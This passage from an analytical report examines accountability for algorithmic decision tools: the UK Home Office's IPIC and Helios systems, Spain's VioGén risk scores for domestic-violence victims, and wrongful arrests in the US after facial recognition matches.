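The unequal paperwork also weakens accountability, even when officials review recommendations carefully. Officials must give a reason in the tool when they reject a recommendation, but not when they accept one. A migrant who later wants to know why the Home Office acted against him may therefore find that the official who approved the recommendation recorded no reason in IPIC, though there could be reasons elsewhere in his file. For accountability, the Home Office needs explanations of accepted recommendations more than of rejected ones. Requiring a sentence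 for both would take time, and some officials would paste in the same sentence every time, but accepting would at least no longer involve less paperwork than rejecting.

### The grounds for secrecy

The Home Office relied on section 31(1)(e) of the Freedom of Information Act, which lets public bodies withhold information if releasing it would harm, or would be likely to harm, immigration controls. At first it refused to release any of the training materials or screen information. It issued redacted versions on 1 October 2024, almost a year after the request, once the ICO had served a formal notice requiring it to respond.

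The Home Office mainly argued that people who knew how the tool filters and ranks cases could arrange their affairs to stay low on the list, and that the filters could reveal unannounced enforcement operations by showing which kinds of cases it was about to prioritise.

The requester replied that knowing what a tool recommends is different from knowing how it arrives at a recommendation. To game IPIC, a migrant would need to know how much weight each factor carries and be able to change the factors that count against him. This is a good argument for publishing a list of the actions IPIC can recommend, since that would help few people evade enforcement, but it is less convincing for publishing the detailed conditions. Some factors, such as date of birth, can't be changed, but a migrant who learned that a pending application took him off the list of enforcement cases could file a hopeless one.

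The ICO sided with the Home Office on 11 November 2024. It needed to find only that harm was likely, and it decided that the public interest in effective immigration control outweighed the interest in transparency. The Home Office had cited an earlier case in which the ICO let it withhold its criteria for deciding which marriages to investigate as possible shams. The Information Rights Tribunal dismissed an appeal against that earlier decision.

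The ICO did not rule on whether IPIC complies with data protection law. The requester had raised possible breaches, but the ICO considered them largely irrelevant to a case about disclosure. It still accepted the Home Office's statement that IPIC does not make automated decisions or involve profiling. The requester had asked why the department considered the tool to be profiling with a significant effect on people, which implies that the Home Office had classified it that way elsewhere. The notice doesn't explain the apparent contradiction.

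### The complaint of August 2025

On 18 August 2025, Privacy International filed a complaint with the ICO about IPIC and a second Home Office tool. Computer Weekly's *ICO investigates lawfulness of algorithms used in immigration enforcement* describes a 94-page legal submission arguing that the tools' design limits human involvement and nudges caseworkers to accept the recommendations. Privacy International says that people whose data goes through IPIC are told nothing about it, that the Home Office has not shown why it needs so much sensitive data, and that it may keep some of that data for at least five years after deleting the rest.

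The second tool, the Electronic Monitoring Review Tool, helps officials decide whether migrants on bail should keep wearing GPS ankle tags. The Home Office used it in more than 1,700 reviews over 80 days in 2023. The tool calculates a "harm score" that sets the minimum time a person must wear the tag. At each quarterly review, it then recommends keeping the tag or moving the person to a device they don't have to wear. The reviewer can only accept or reject the recommendation. Privacy International also found signs of an unpublished policy under which the tool treats any loss of contact with a tag as a breach of bail, even though such devices have well-documented problems.

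The complaint looks stronger for the tagging tool than for IPIC. With IPIC, the Home Office can point to a caseworker who must agree before anything happens. Privacy International says the tagging tool's harm score sets a minimum period of tagging without any meaningful human decision, so it is hard to say who approved that part of the result. The Home Office also did no separate impact assessment for the tagging tool and relied on the one for IPIC, on the grounds that the two work in similar ways.

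The department says in response to such criticism that people make the decisions. It told the ICO in 2024 that a person reviews every IPIC recommendation when a decision would affect an irregular migrant. This addresses the claim that software alone decides, but critics also question the quality of the review, and the test in UK law is whether human involvement was meaningful.

Privacy International wants an enforcement notice that would stop the Home Office from processing personal data through either tool, or at least make it comply with the law. After an earlier complaint from the group, the ICO took formal action against the Home Office for failing to assess how intrusive it was to track asylum seekers continuously with GPS tags.

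Computer Weekly reported in 2025 that the ICO was investigating the new complaint. The ICO does not appear to have announced a decision by early December 2026, more than fifteen months after Privacy International filed the complaint. In November 2026 an ICO spokesperson said the regulator was "actively engaging with the Home Office" on immigration matters, but did not mention IPIC.

In October 2026 another campaign group, Open Rights Group, published *Automated Discrimination*, a report on the Home Office's use of AI. UA.News' *ORG says AI is being secretly used by the UK Home Office*, which summarises coverage in the Guardian, describes IPIC, one of the tools it discusses, as a system for prioritising and assessing immigration cases. Open Rights Group mainly objects to secrecy. It found that the department tests AI with almost no public disclosure, and it wants an open register of government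 AI tools. The UA.News summary includes no new evidence about how often caseworkers accept IPIC's recommendations.

The Home Office replied that AI does not replace human decisions and that it plans to publish updated results on how its tools perform. Acceptance rates for IPIC would be useful to include. But the department could leave IPIC out on the grounds that it isn't AI, since the department has already told the ICO that nobody trained the tool.

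### Wrong records in the caseworking system

Even carefully written rules can produce wrong recommendations if the records IPIC uses are wrong. Privacy International points to thousands of cases in which Home Office systems listed people under the wrong name, photograph or immigration status, and argues that nothing would stop IPIC from recommending these people for enforcement. Biometric Update's *UK data watchdog to investigate country’s troubled immigration IT systems* reported that errors in the immigration database had affected more than 76,000 people, and that the ICO would look into incidents involving Atlas, the system caseworkers use to manage applications.

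The Home Office announced in *Transforming our caseworking system to improve outcomes for our users* (2025) that Atlas had fully replaced its predecessor, the Case Information Database, so caseworkers now have no older system to fall back on. Privacy International's 2024 analysis doesn't identify anyone whom IPIC wrongly recommended because of a faulty record, so this remains a risk rather than a demonstrated harm. The regulator did find a failure of this kind at the border.

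### Helios and the records that officers could not correct

Helios is a records system that lets UK border officers search watchlists that other bodies maintain in separate databases. It does not recommend actions. An officer who finds a match may hold the traveller for further checks. The Home Office switched to Helios on 2 October 2024, and in November 2026 the ICO reprimanded it for doing so without a working way to correct mistakes.

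Under the previous system, a dedicated team fixed inaccurate records in real time. According to the ICO's *Home Office reprimanded after personal information failings at UK border*, Helios users now can't amend a record themselves and have to ask the owner of the original data to do it. There is a good case for this arrangement, because it avoids outdated copies like the one that affected Klein. If officers search the original records directly, one correction at the source should be enough.

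But the owner has to hear about the mistake, and the Home Office launched Helios without a dedicated way for officers to report one. Between 2 and 11 October 2024, staff sent 87 correction requests to the old team, which could no longer change the records. The Home Office had also told staff to leave personal information out of their reports. The ICO found that this made it virtually impossible to supply the details needed to correct someone's record. The Home Office admitted that some staff may not have reported errors because they didn't know how.

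A temporary online form became available on 25 October 2025, nearly thirteen months after the launch. It let officers identify cases securely by reference number. By March 2026 they had submitted more than 6,500 reports, and the Home Office had removed around 5,000 incorrect records.

These figures suggest that the 87 early requests covered only a small part of the problem. Staff sent about nine requests a day in the first ten days, then at least 40 a day on average over the following five months, once they had a working form. Some of those later reports were probably about errors officers had noticed months earlier, and more than one officer may have reported the same record. Even so, roughly three incorrect records disappeared for every four reports, so officers were usually right when they reported an error.

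The ICO says in its summary that inaccurate information led to people being wrongly detained for additional checks, but it doesn't say how many. Elsewhere it refers more cautiously to potential harm, including the possibility that officers refused someone entry. A mistaken watchlist entry at an airport might delay a traveller for a few hours or make them miss a trip, but an outdated record in military targeting can lead to deaths.

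Biometric Update's *ICO reprimands UK Home Office over border watchlist errors* describes Helios as a collaboration between Border Force, the part of the Home Office that staffs the border, and BAE Systems, Europe's largest defence contractor. BAE's website advertises the "dedicated, innovative and agile cutover process" by which Helios went into service. The ICO reprimanded the Home Office because the law makes the organisation that decides how and why to use personal data responsible for keeping it accurate. The ICO's press release does not mention BAE, which leaves open whether BAE warned the department about the missing correction process and whether the contract required one.

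Border officers had little control over this. They could question a traveller more carefully if a record looked wrong, but they couldn't prevent the same record from getting that person stopped again on the next trip. Thompson's advice to describe a failure narrowly is useful here. Saying that "the Home Office started using Helios before staff had a way to report errors" directs attention to whoever approved the launch, whereas "people were held because of bad data" could involve dozens of agencies. The ICO did not name that person in its release. It concluded that a reprimand, which carries no fine, was proportionate, and told the Home Office to make sure that the permanent replacement for its temporary form works.

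## Spain's police risk scores for victims of domestic violence

Police in most of Spain use the VioGén system to estimate how likely a man is to attack his partner or former partner again after she reports him. The score determines how much protection she gets, and there isn't enough for everyone. People therefore mostly fear that the police will do too little, whereas at the border and in immigration detention the obvious danger is that officials will act against someone harmless.

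The Interior Ministry launched VioGén in 2007, three years after Spain passed a law on violence against women. Baena (2026) reports 111,166 active and supervised cases. The ministry designs the questionnaire, sets the cut-offs and monitors how police forces use the system, so it both configures the system and supervises its use.

### From a complaint to a level of protection

The officers who take a complaint fill in a form about the attack, the man's history and the woman's circumstances. The 2019 version has 35 questions, such as whether threats have escalated in the last six months. Under the Interior Ministry's current rules, *Instrucción 1/2025, de la Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad* (2025), officers must complete the form themselves and never have the victim do it. They should also check her account against witnesses, relatives and documents. They answer each question with yes, no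 or don't know. The software adds up the weights of the risk factors and assigns a risk level, which officers can raise but not lower.

Each level carries compulsory measures, on top of those for the levels below it.

| Level | Main police measures | Next review within |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 24-hour contact numbers, safety advice, calls or visits | 90 days, or 60 if a court has imposed measures on the man |
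| Medium | Occasional patrols at her home, work and children's school; a shelter place if appropriate | 30 days |
| High | Frequent random checks on the man's movements; a request to prosecutors for an electronic tag | 7 days |
| Extreme | Permanent protection in person; intensive control of the man's movements | 72 hours |

Until 2025 there was a fifth level below low, "no apreciado", meaning that the assessment had found no particular risk.

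The ban on lowering a risk level makes sense if the worst mistake is to leave someone unprotected, but patrols outside one woman's home are not available to another. A Guardia Civil commander in Seville told reporters that his teams receive about 20 new cases a day and could not protect every victim.

Scarce resources also influenced the cut-offs. *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022), by the algorithm-auditing organisation Eticas, describes how ministry researchers chose them for an earlier version of the form. A woman could in theory score from 0 to about 77 points, with "no apreciado" ending at 9.4 and "extreme" starting above 45.3. The researchers wanted the lowest cut-off to miss few women who would be attacked again, even if that meant more false alarms. They also wanted the number of women at each level to be proportionate to the available resources.

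VioGén's cut-offs don't change automatically when budgets fall, and the number of women at medium risk or above rose from about 3,000 in 2015 to almost 9,000 in 2021. Eticas therefore goes too far when it concludes that VioGén gives only as many extreme scores as the police can afford. But a woman who scored just below the cut-off for "medium" may have gone without patrols partly because patrols were scarce, while her file recorded her risk as low.

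### What 95% agreement can mean

Officers reportedly keep the level that VioGén assigns in about 95% of cases. Eticas takes this figure from a 2014 work by Zurita Bayona, which predates the forms that police have used since 2016. Officials gave the New York Times the same figure, according to *An algorithm told police she was safe then her husband killed her* (2024), The Star's reprint of the newspaper's investigation. The article gives no date or method for the figure, so the officials may have been citing a new measurement or repeating the old one.

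The agreement rate alone can't establish Eticas's claim that officers are delegating their judgement to the software and that VioGén is, in practice, an automated system. Suppose two police stations each assess 1,000 women, and at each station the score is too low for 60 of them. Officers at the first station investigate every case and raise the risk level for 50 women, 45 of whom are among the 60. Officers at the second rarely look beyond the score. They also raise the level for 50 women, mostly those who came with a lawyer, but only 5 of the 50 are among the 60. Both stations have an agreement rate of 95%, but the first leaves 15 women with too little protection and the second leaves 55.

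The one-way rule makes the figure even harder to interpret. An officer who thinks a score is too high can't lower it, so she counts as agreeing in the statistics. Officers also answer the questions that produce the score. One who believes a woman is in danger may answer yes to the borderline questions and then have no reason to raise the level. That officer also counts as accepting the software's score, although her own judgement helped produce it.

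To tell whether officers check the scores or defer to them, the ministry could compare what later happened to women whose risk levels officers raised with what happened to those whose levels they left unchanged. It could also ask officers for their own estimate before they see the score, as the Spanish researcher Ujué Agudo recommends. Controlled experiments on deference often use this method.

Officers may still defer to the score in some cases, because raising a level creates compulsory work, often for their own unit. A police union told the New York Times that in some places one officer is responsible for more than 100 victims. The 2025 rules partly address this. Officers who can't provide what a level requires must tell whoever controls the staff and equipment and record the problem in VioGén, so a manager who then does nothing can't easily claim not to have known.

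### How well the score predicts violence

Most published tests of VioGén come from people who helped build it or who work for the ministry or the police. Eticas summarises the main ones. To develop and test the general score, researchers followed 3,907 women from when they reported violence in autumn 2015 until the end of April 2016. They used 60% of the cases to build the model and the other 40% to validate it.

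In 2019 the ministry added a separate scale for the risk of homicide. Its developers reported that it identified 84% of the cases that ended in a killing and correctly cleared 60% of the others. According to the ministry, about 0.03% of reported victims since 2007, or 30 in every 100,000, were killed by a partner or former partner after an assessment. At the reported rates, the scale would flag about 25 of those 30, along with some 40,000 women who would not be killed. The ministry is right that homicide is too rare to predict accurately. A flag can still be useful because it prompts a warning to the judge and a recommendation for further assessment, which cost much less than a permanent guard.

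In reports from a Spanish judicial agency, The New York Times found risk levels for 98 women who were later killed. VioGén had rated 55 of them negligible or low risk, the two levels with the least protection. The ministry objects that some of these killings happened more than a year after the first assessment and that a different partner committed others. Between 2015 and 2021, 87% to 94% of active cases were at the two lowest levels, so if the levels were unrelated to homicide, one would expect roughly 85 to 92 of the 98 women to be there. The comparison is rough because levels change over time, but it suggests that VioGén does pick out some of the women in most danger.

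Eticas offered the ministry a free, confidential internal audit of the system. The audit never took place, so Eticas used public court data instead. Between 2009 and 2019, in the regions that VioGén covers, 126 women had reported violence to the police before a partner or former partner killed them. Eticas counted the 71 who had no protection order as the system's false negatives. But the data contained no VioGén scores, and judges decide on protection orders, so some of those women may have had high scores and been refused an order.

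For the same reason, the audit's evidence can't support its claim that VioGén gave lower scores to women without children. Among the women killed, 48 of the 100 with children had protection, compared with 6 of the 21 without children. If four more of those 21 had received protection, the two rates would have been almost equal.

The audit's interviews offer better evidence about the answers that go into the form. Eticas spoke to 31 women, whom it found through a survivors' organisation, and acknowledges that the sample isn't representative. More than 80% described problems with the questionnaire, including having to answer it while in shock, and 35% said nobody had told them their risk level. A woman called Luz told the New York Times that police had repeatedly rated her low risk because she was too afraid and ashamed to tell them everything. Her level rose to extreme after she got help from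 a specialist lawyer.

The ministry defends the system mainly by saying that violence has fallen. Its figures show that repeat attacks have dropped from 40% of cases to about 15% since 2007. Belén Crego, who runs the system, said in January 2026 that killings had fallen by more than 20% since official records began, according to La Voz de Galicia's *Bajo la lupa el sistema de protección VioGén, que ampliará sus indicadores* (2026).

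VioGén may well have contributed to the fall in repeat attacks, since it gave every police station a standard procedure and a schedule of follow-ups. But many more women now report violence. If the additional cases are milder on average, the share with repeat attacks would fall even if VioGén had no effect. Spain has also introduced specialised courts and electronic tags for abusers. An experiment could isolate the system's effect only by leaving some women without it, which would be unethical. In The Markup's *Police are looking to algorithms to predict domestic violence* (2022), the criminologist Juan José Medina Ariza called the question of whether such tools prevent violence the "gigantic elephant in the room".

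### The killing of Stefany González Escarraman

In September 2016 Stefany González Escarraman, who was 26 and lived near Seville, told the Guardia Civil that her husband had punched her in the face and choked her. Officers interviewed her for about five hours and completed the assessment. The result was "no apreciado", and the officers did not raise it. The next day a judge refused her a protection order, citing the risk score and the husband's lack of a criminal record. About a month later her husband stabbed her to death in front of their children.

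Her parents and children claimed compensation from the state. They did not have to prove that a particular officer had done anything wrong, because Spain's constitution entitles people to compensation for harm caused by the operation of public services. Spain's National Court ruled in their favour on 30 September 2020. The Interior Ministry had to pay €20,000 to each parent and €70,000 to each child, a total of €180,000, according to The Local's *Spanish court orders compensation for gender victim's family* (2020).

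*La responsabilidad patrimonial del Estado por defectuoso control de la valoración* (Magro Servet, 2021) sets out the court's reasoning. The court identified a chain of conduct: the husband's attack, the judge's refusal to issue an order and the officers' failure to recognise the risk. It accepted that the police assessment did not bind the judge and that the officers had followed the formal steps. But it held that the 2004 law required them to do more than complete formalities, and that their job was to prevent further violence as far as possible.

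The court did not clear the judge. The family had not claimed for judicial error, which requires a separate procedure, and González Escarraman had not appealed against the refusal. The judge had treated the score as evidence that González Escarraman was safe, although the law left that assessment to the court. The officers had the power to raise the risk level but left it unchanged. The judge and the officers could each blame the other or the software.

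Estévez Mendoza, in *Inteligencia artificial y violencia contra las mujeres*, describes the ruling as compensation for a "calculation error", which suggests a fault in the software. The court, however, referred to an omission by the officers. The distinction would matter if a company had supplied VioGén or if the family had sued the officers personally. But the ministry was liable either way, so the court could compensate the family without deciding whether the questionnaire was poor or the officers had used it badly. That is simpler for victims' families, but it gives the ministry less guidance about what to fix.

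Failing to protect a victim also raises a problem of causation that the wrongful detention of Marta Klein does not, because patrols might not have stopped the husband. Magro Servet concedes that nobody can know whether a different assessment would have changed the outcome. The court asked whether recognising the risk could have led to protection capable of preventing the killing. Another approach in Spanish legal scholarship is to compensate families for the lost chance of protection, which means estimating how likely protection was to work.

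A low score can also discourage people other than the officer who accepted it from acting. Lobna Hemid reported her husband near Madrid in January 2022, and police left her risk score at low. She won a restraining order a few days later, but relatives said he ignored it and moved to within 500 metres of her home. Her brother-in-law asked her publicly appointed lawyer for help, and the lawyer told him the police would do nothing because the score was low. Her husband killed her seven weeks after her first report. The score was an estimate from the night of the attack she had reported, and his reported breaches of the order should have prompted a new assessment.

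### The revised system

Police began using a new platform, VioGén 2, in October 2024, and the new rules took effect in mid-2025. The biggest change to the risk levels was the removal of "no apreciado". The ministry acknowledged that the name was inaccurate, since some women at that level later suffered serious attacks.

Relabelling "no apreciado" cases as low-risk changed protection less than the new label suggests. Under the 2019 rules, police reviewed "no apreciado" cases within 90 days and low-risk cases within 60, according to Martínez Garay, García Ortiz and colleagues. Now the 60-day limit applies to low-risk cases with court measures in force, and the 90-day limit to those without. A woman who would once have been rated "no apreciado" may therefore wait as long as before, and one who was already rated low-risk may wait longer if she has no court measures in force.

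Officers' discretion changed little, because they could already raise a risk level but not lower it. The rules describe the final decision as the officer's, "in agreement or disagreement" with the system, but an officer who disagrees can only raise the level. The rules also specify that VioGén does not use machine learning and that its cut-offs don't change as it runs. Officers must now tell each woman her risk level and the main reasons for it, in a form that leaves a record.

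Assessing the first year for the ministry in January 2026, Crego called the move to the new platform "very positive" from a technical and operational point of view, according to El País' *El sistema Viogén ampliará sus indicadores de riesgo e incluirá la violencia* (2026). That assessment concerns speed and ease of use and doesn't show whether the scores have improved. The same week, Spanish newspapers covered the killing of a 33-year-old woman in Alhaurín el Grande, near Málaga, whom VioGén had rated low risk.

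A more thorough review is under way. El Español's *VioGén 2.0, el nuevo sistema del Gobierno que 'blinda' a víctimas* (2026) reported in May that Crímina, a research centre at Miguel Hernández University, had won a tender to validate and recalibrate the system. The centre's researchers are testing which questions still predict violence and whether AI techniques would improve the results. Its director said the ministry's one "red line" was that an algorithm can't decide by itself. Crímina is outside the ministry but works for it, so the review will be more independent than earlier studies, but it won't be the open audit that Eticas wanted.

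The ministry also plans to add questions about digital abuse, violence during pregnancy, threats to kill children and attempted strangulation. Juan José López Ossorio, a psychologist who helped create VioGén, told El País that strangulation is the main indicator of lethal violence when a man has already been physically violent. González Escarraman reported being choked in 2016. Officers can raise a risk level to account for danger signs that the form leaves out, but the ministry was better placed than officers in Sanlúcar la Mayor to know how much strangulation mattered.

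## Facial recognition matches treated as investigative leads

In Spain, a judge treated a low VioGén score as evidence that a woman was safe, although it was only an estimate. American police forces try to prevent a similar mistake with facial recognition by printing a warning on the results that a match is only an investigative lead and that detectives need other evidence before making an arrest. The American Civil Liberties Union of Maryland says police had received such a warning in most known wrongful arrests involving facial recognition.

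### What a search returns

*Expert Witness Report by Dr. Michael C King* (2023) explains how a facial recognition search works. King, a biometrics researcher, wrote it for the lawyers of Robert Williams, whom Detroit police wrongly arrested in 2020. An analyst uploads a picture of the unknown person, called the probe image. The software finds the face and converts it into a template, a mathematical description of its features. It then compares this template with those of every photo in the database, scores each pair for similarity, and lists the photos with the highest scores first.

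The score measures how alike two images are according to one vendor's algorithm, so a score of 93% doesn't mean there is a 93% chance that they show the same person. In 2024, deputies in Florida arrested Robert Dillon on suspicion of trying to lure a child out of a restaurant 300 miles from his home. According to Reason's *ACLU Sues After Facial Recognition Falsely Identifies Florida Man* (2026), a police report gave the software's confidence in the match as 93%. Prosecutors dropped the case after his lawyer showed that he had been at work.

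An agency can set a similarity threshold so that the software shows only candidates who score above it. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but increases misses, as in the border example. Vendors recommend a setting, but the agency can lower it or switch it off, as the Michigan State Police appear to have done. Each of the two algorithms in their system returned either 243 candidates or none. At least 242 of those 243 candidates are the wrong person, and all 243 are wrong if the right person isn't in the database.

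Large databases make convincing mistakes more likely because they contain more lookalikes. Michigan's database held about 49 million photos, including driving licence photos. King cites tests by the US standards institute, NIST, in which false-positive rates often differed between demographic groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100. His own research found higher rates for Black Americans than for white Americans.

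Nobody could look through 49 million photos by hand. The best algorithms have reached 99.99% accuracy on a database of 12 million mugshots under ideal conditions, but a blurred frame from a shop camera falls far short of those conditions.

### How a resemblance became a warrant

In October 2018 a man stole five watches from a Shinola shop in Detroit. The shop's cameras filmed him from above, with a baseball cap shading his face. Five months later, a Detroit detective asked his department's crime intelligence unit for a facial recognition search, and the unit passed the request to the Michigan State Police.

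The state police analyst cropped one frame and searched with it. King estimates that the image had 17 to 20 pixels between the eyes. Vendors had told him that false matches become much more likely below 35. An FBI system returned no candidates. The state's own system, supplied by DataWorks Plus, used two algorithms. One left Williams out of its list, and the other ranked him ninth, using the photo from an expired driving licence. His current licence photo was also in the database, but neither algorithm returned it. King thinks this should have been an obvious sign that the match was doubtful.

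The analyst picked Williams as the closest likeness. She rated the image "poor" and noted that eight of the 13 features on her form were wholly or partly hidden. Her supervisor received only the two photos, without the other candidates, and approved the match in four minutes. The intelligence unit in Detroit then forwarded the match to the detectives without comparing the faces.

The ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2023) gives Williams's account of what followed. Detective Donald Bussa, who took over the case in May 2019, could not get the shop's staff to view a photo lineup, so he turned to a security contractor who had seen only the video. Another detective told her that facial recognition had already produced a match. She compared six photos with a still from the video and picked Williams.

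Bussa wrote in his warrant request that facial recognition "came back with a hit". He did not mention that the contractor had never seen the thief in person or that the match came from an expired licence. None of his usual supervisors was in the office, so he got a signature from a sergeant in timekeeping who had no investigative experience. The prosecutor's office and a magistrate approved the request without seeing the video. The match and the witness's identification both came from the same blurred footage, although they looked like two separate pieces of evidence.

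Police arrested Williams outside his home on 9 January 2020, in front of his wife and two young daughters, and jailed him for about 30 hours. During questioning he held the picture of the thief next to his own face, and the officers realised they had the wrong man. Prosecutors dropped the charge two weeks later.

### Whom the disclaimer protects

The state police had printed on the report, in capital letters, that it was not a positive identification and not probable cause, the legal standard for an arrest in the United States. The disclaimer was accurate, and it also gave everyone who handled the search an answer to any later complaint. The analyst could say that she had supplied a lead and told the detectives to investigate further. The vendor could say that its software had found similar faces, as intended. King concludes that the system "did what it was configured to do". According to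 the ACLU's *Williams v. City of Detroit*, Williams sued the detective, the city and the police chief, but not the state police or the vendor.

The warning works like an operating manual, which in Matthias's account transfers responsibility from a machine's maker to its operator. That transfer is fair only if the operator knows how much checking the result requires. The detectives received one photo of Williams, without its similarity score or the other candidates, and Bussa had no training in how to judge a match.

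James Craig, the police chief at the time, blamed "sloppy" investigative work. He also said that facial recognition used alone would misidentify people about 96% of the time, so the department's leadership knew how weak an unchecked match was. Yet the department had no facial recognition policy when detectives requested the search. In a statement quoted in WXYZ's *Detroit Police Department and ACLU reach agreement*, it said that general policies on technology, identification and arrests had guided its officers. Later in 2019 it required a second examiner to review matches and stopped using the technology for non-violent thefts, but it did not apply the new rules to existing leads. Officers arrested Williams more than three months after the change.

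Bussa had the clearest duty to check, and he left out facts the magistrate needed. But the warning required him only to investigate further, and a detective could easily think that a photo lineup counted.

### Why a lineup is poor confirmation

In an ordinary lineup, a witness who picks the suspect adds new evidence, because the police suspected that person for reasons other than appearance. After a face search, the police suspect someone because he looks like the person on camera, so the same resemblance may lead a witness to pick an innocent man. The ACLU's *Summary of Detroit Facial Recognition Settlement Agreement (Williams v. City of Detroit)* (2024) describes this as essentially a "rigged lineup".

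*What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images* (Argueta, Bowyer and colleagues, 2026) tested how an algorithm's closest wrong match affects accuracy in photo lineups. The 104 student participants studied photos of a man until they could tell him apart from others, took a short break, and then viewed six photos one at a time. Some lineups included the man, while others replaced him with the closest lookalike an algorithm could find among 500, 5,000 or about 24,000 police booking photos. The other five faces (fillers) stayed the same.

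| Source of the lookalike | Picked the lookalike | Picked one of the five fillers | Correctly picked nobody |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 photos | 8% | 32% | 60% |
| 5,000 photos | 9% | 34% | 57% |
| 24,000 photos | 20% | 42% | 38% |

With the largest gallery, participants picked the lookalike more than twice as often as the average filler. They were also somewhat more confident than people who picked someone from the 5,000-photo lineups. When the real man was present, 55% picked him.

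A lineup may therefore add little to a facial recognition match. Suppose police have 1,000 leads, of which 100 are correct, and show every suspect to a witness. At the rates in the experiment, witnesses would identify about 55 of the 100 guilty people and about 182 of the 900 innocent ones, so more than three-quarters of the identifications would be wrong.

The real proportion could be quite different. The participants studied photographs rather than witnessing a crime, and every face belonged to a Black man, so the results may not carry over to other groups. But Michigan's database was about 2,000 times larger than the biggest gallery in the experiment, which would tend to produce closer lookalikes. An Indiana law in effect since 2026 forbids police to hold a lineup after a face search unless they have other evidence against the suspect.

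### Detroit's settlement

Detroit settled with Williams in June 2024 without admitting liability. The city paid him $300,000, according to ABC News' *Detroit paying $300,000 to man wrongly accused of theft*. The agreement replaced a general warning with specific duties, which the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan can enforce until June 2028. It is attached to the court's *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal With Prejudice* (2024).

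| What happened to Williams | What the police must do now |
|---|---|
| Police searched for a shoplifter | Search only in cases of homicide, robbery, sexual assault, aggravated assault or first-degree home invasion |
| Nobody in Detroit checked the match | Have two examiners and a supervisor sign it, and reject unsuitable images |
| The current licence photo did not match | Record how many other photos of the person are in the database, with their dates |
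| A contractor who had only seen the video viewed the lineup | Show lineups only to people who saw the suspect in person |
| The lineup followed directly from the match | Find independent, reliable evidence before holding a lineup |
| A match and a lineup were enough for a warrant | Find further independent evidence, even if a witness picks the suspect |
| A timekeeping sergeant approved the request | Get written approval from two commanding officers |

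The police must also give the search records to prosecutors in any case that leads to charges, and an officer who breaks the rules can be dismissed. The department agreed to audit arrests and warrants that followed face searches between 2017 and 2023, and to tell prosecutors about any that lacked independent evidence.

Another rule bans the matched photo from lineups, but this would not have helped Williams. Bussa had used Williams's current licence photo instead of the matched one, and it still showed a man who looked like the thief. The requirement for independent evidence matters much more. Bussa could have met it only by investigating where Williams was at the time of the theft, and the complaint says that Williams was driving home from work.

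### Fargo and West Fargo blame each other

Searches often involve more than one agency. WUWF's *How an AI facial recognition tool led to a Florida man's wrongful* (2026) reports that in Dillon's case, one sheriff's office maintained the database, a second searched it, and a town police force obtained the warrant. A similar arrangement in North Dakota ended in a public dispute.

In July 2025 US Marshals arrested Angela Lipps in Tennessee on a warrant from Fargo, a city she says she has never visited. Fargo's detectives were looking for a woman who had used a fake military ID to withdraw tens of thousands of dollars from other people's bank accounts. Lipps spent more than five months in custody. According to MPR News' *Fargo police chief apologizes for mistakes in AI-aided arrest* (2026), the lead came from the West Fargo police, who were working on a similar case and had run facial recognition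 on photos from the suspects' fake IDs. Fargo's detectives wrongly assumed that West Fargo had run it on the surveillance footage too.

This was a serious misunderstanding, because the person carrying a fake ID may not be the person in its photo. Even a correct match could have led police to someone who had nothing to do with the fraud.

Fargo's police first said they had used the right safeguards. A week later, in March 2026, Chief Dave Zibolski apologised for mistakes in the investigation, though not to Lipps. He said West Fargo's system was "part of the issue". In remarks reported by KEYT, he said his department's leaders had not known that West Fargo had bought facial recognition software and would not have allowed its use. West Fargo used Clearview AI, which searches billions of photos collected from the internet. West Fargo's police replied that they had shared the lead because Fargo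 asked for it. They had not charged anyone in their own case because they did not have enough evidence.

West Fargo has the stronger argument. Its detectives had the same lead and did what the standard disclaimer requires. In Fargo, a detective wrote that Lipps matched the suspect's facial features, body type and hairstyle, and nobody contacted her before the arrest, according to PPC Land's *AI facial recognition locked up the wrong woman for 5 months*. Zibolski didn't know where the match came from, but that doesn't explain why his detectives checked so little. Still, West Fargo could have helped by making clear which image it had searched with, as Detroit's new form requires.

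Zibolski has since banned using other police departments' facial recognition. *Facial Recognition False Arrest* (2026), an article by CaraComp, which sells facial recognition software, reported in November that Fargo's police faced a $10 million lawsuit over a false match and denied wrongdoing.

### At least 16 wrongful arrests

Yu and Wessler's *More than a dozen wrongful arrests due to police reliance* listed 14 people whom US police had wrongly arrested since 2019 after a false match. Lineups contributed to at least seven of the arrests. By June 2026, the ACLU had counted at least 15 wrongful arrests, according to Reason's *He Spent Over 80 Days in Jail After Florida Cops Arrested Him* (2026). Adding Alain Vizcay Osorio, whose case reached a federal judge in Kentucky in November, brings the count to at least 16.

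The true number is probably higher, because people can't report a false match they never hear about. Kimberlee Williams, who is on the ACLU's list, spent six months in jail after her arrest in 2021. The ACLU, which publicised her case only in 2026, says police in Maryland hid their use of facial recognition from the court. But no one can calculate an error rate without knowing how many searches led to correct arrests.

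Police leaders defend facial recognition as one tool among many and agree that a match needs supporting evidence. Detroit's chief, James White, said in 2023 that officers must have other evidence that a suspect had the "means, ability and opportunity" to commit the crime. T.K. Waters, the sheriff in Jacksonville, Florida, said he would probably throw a detective out of his office for offering a match as probable cause. Even the ACLU lawyer Phil Mayor accepts that police can start from a match and then investigate properly.

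Practice in Waters's own office has fallen far short of this. Its software rated Jalil Richardson an 85% match for a man who had sold a stolen car in Jacksonville. Richardson lived 400 miles away, and time cards showed he had been at work. He spent 86 days in custody. The sheriff's office said it was wrong to assume facial recognition had been the deciding factor, but the only other investigative step Reason could identify was showing photo lineups to the witness and his brother.

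Some evidence suggests that stricter rules help. Three of the first eight known arrests, by date, were Detroit cases, the last of them in February 2023, but none of the eight later arrests was. White announced tighter rules in August 2023, and the settlement strengthened them. However, the numbers are small, and cases can take years to emerge. Detroit also limited the crimes for which its officers can search, so there may have been fewer matches to misuse. The second-examiner rule of 2019 had not prevented the arrest in 2023.

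Courts may give other police forces a stronger reason to check matches. Osorio spent time in jail on suspicion of cheque fraud, and prosecutors dropped the charges after he showed that he had not been at the bank. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports that Judge S. Chad Meredith refused to dismiss Osorio's lawsuit against the detective. Meredith held that the constitution forbids arrests that rest only on "an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". At this stage, he also denied the detective qualified immunity, which shields officials from many damages claims. The ruling creates a legal risk for detectives who ignore the disclaimer, but not for whoever supplied the match.

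### Live facial recognition in Britain

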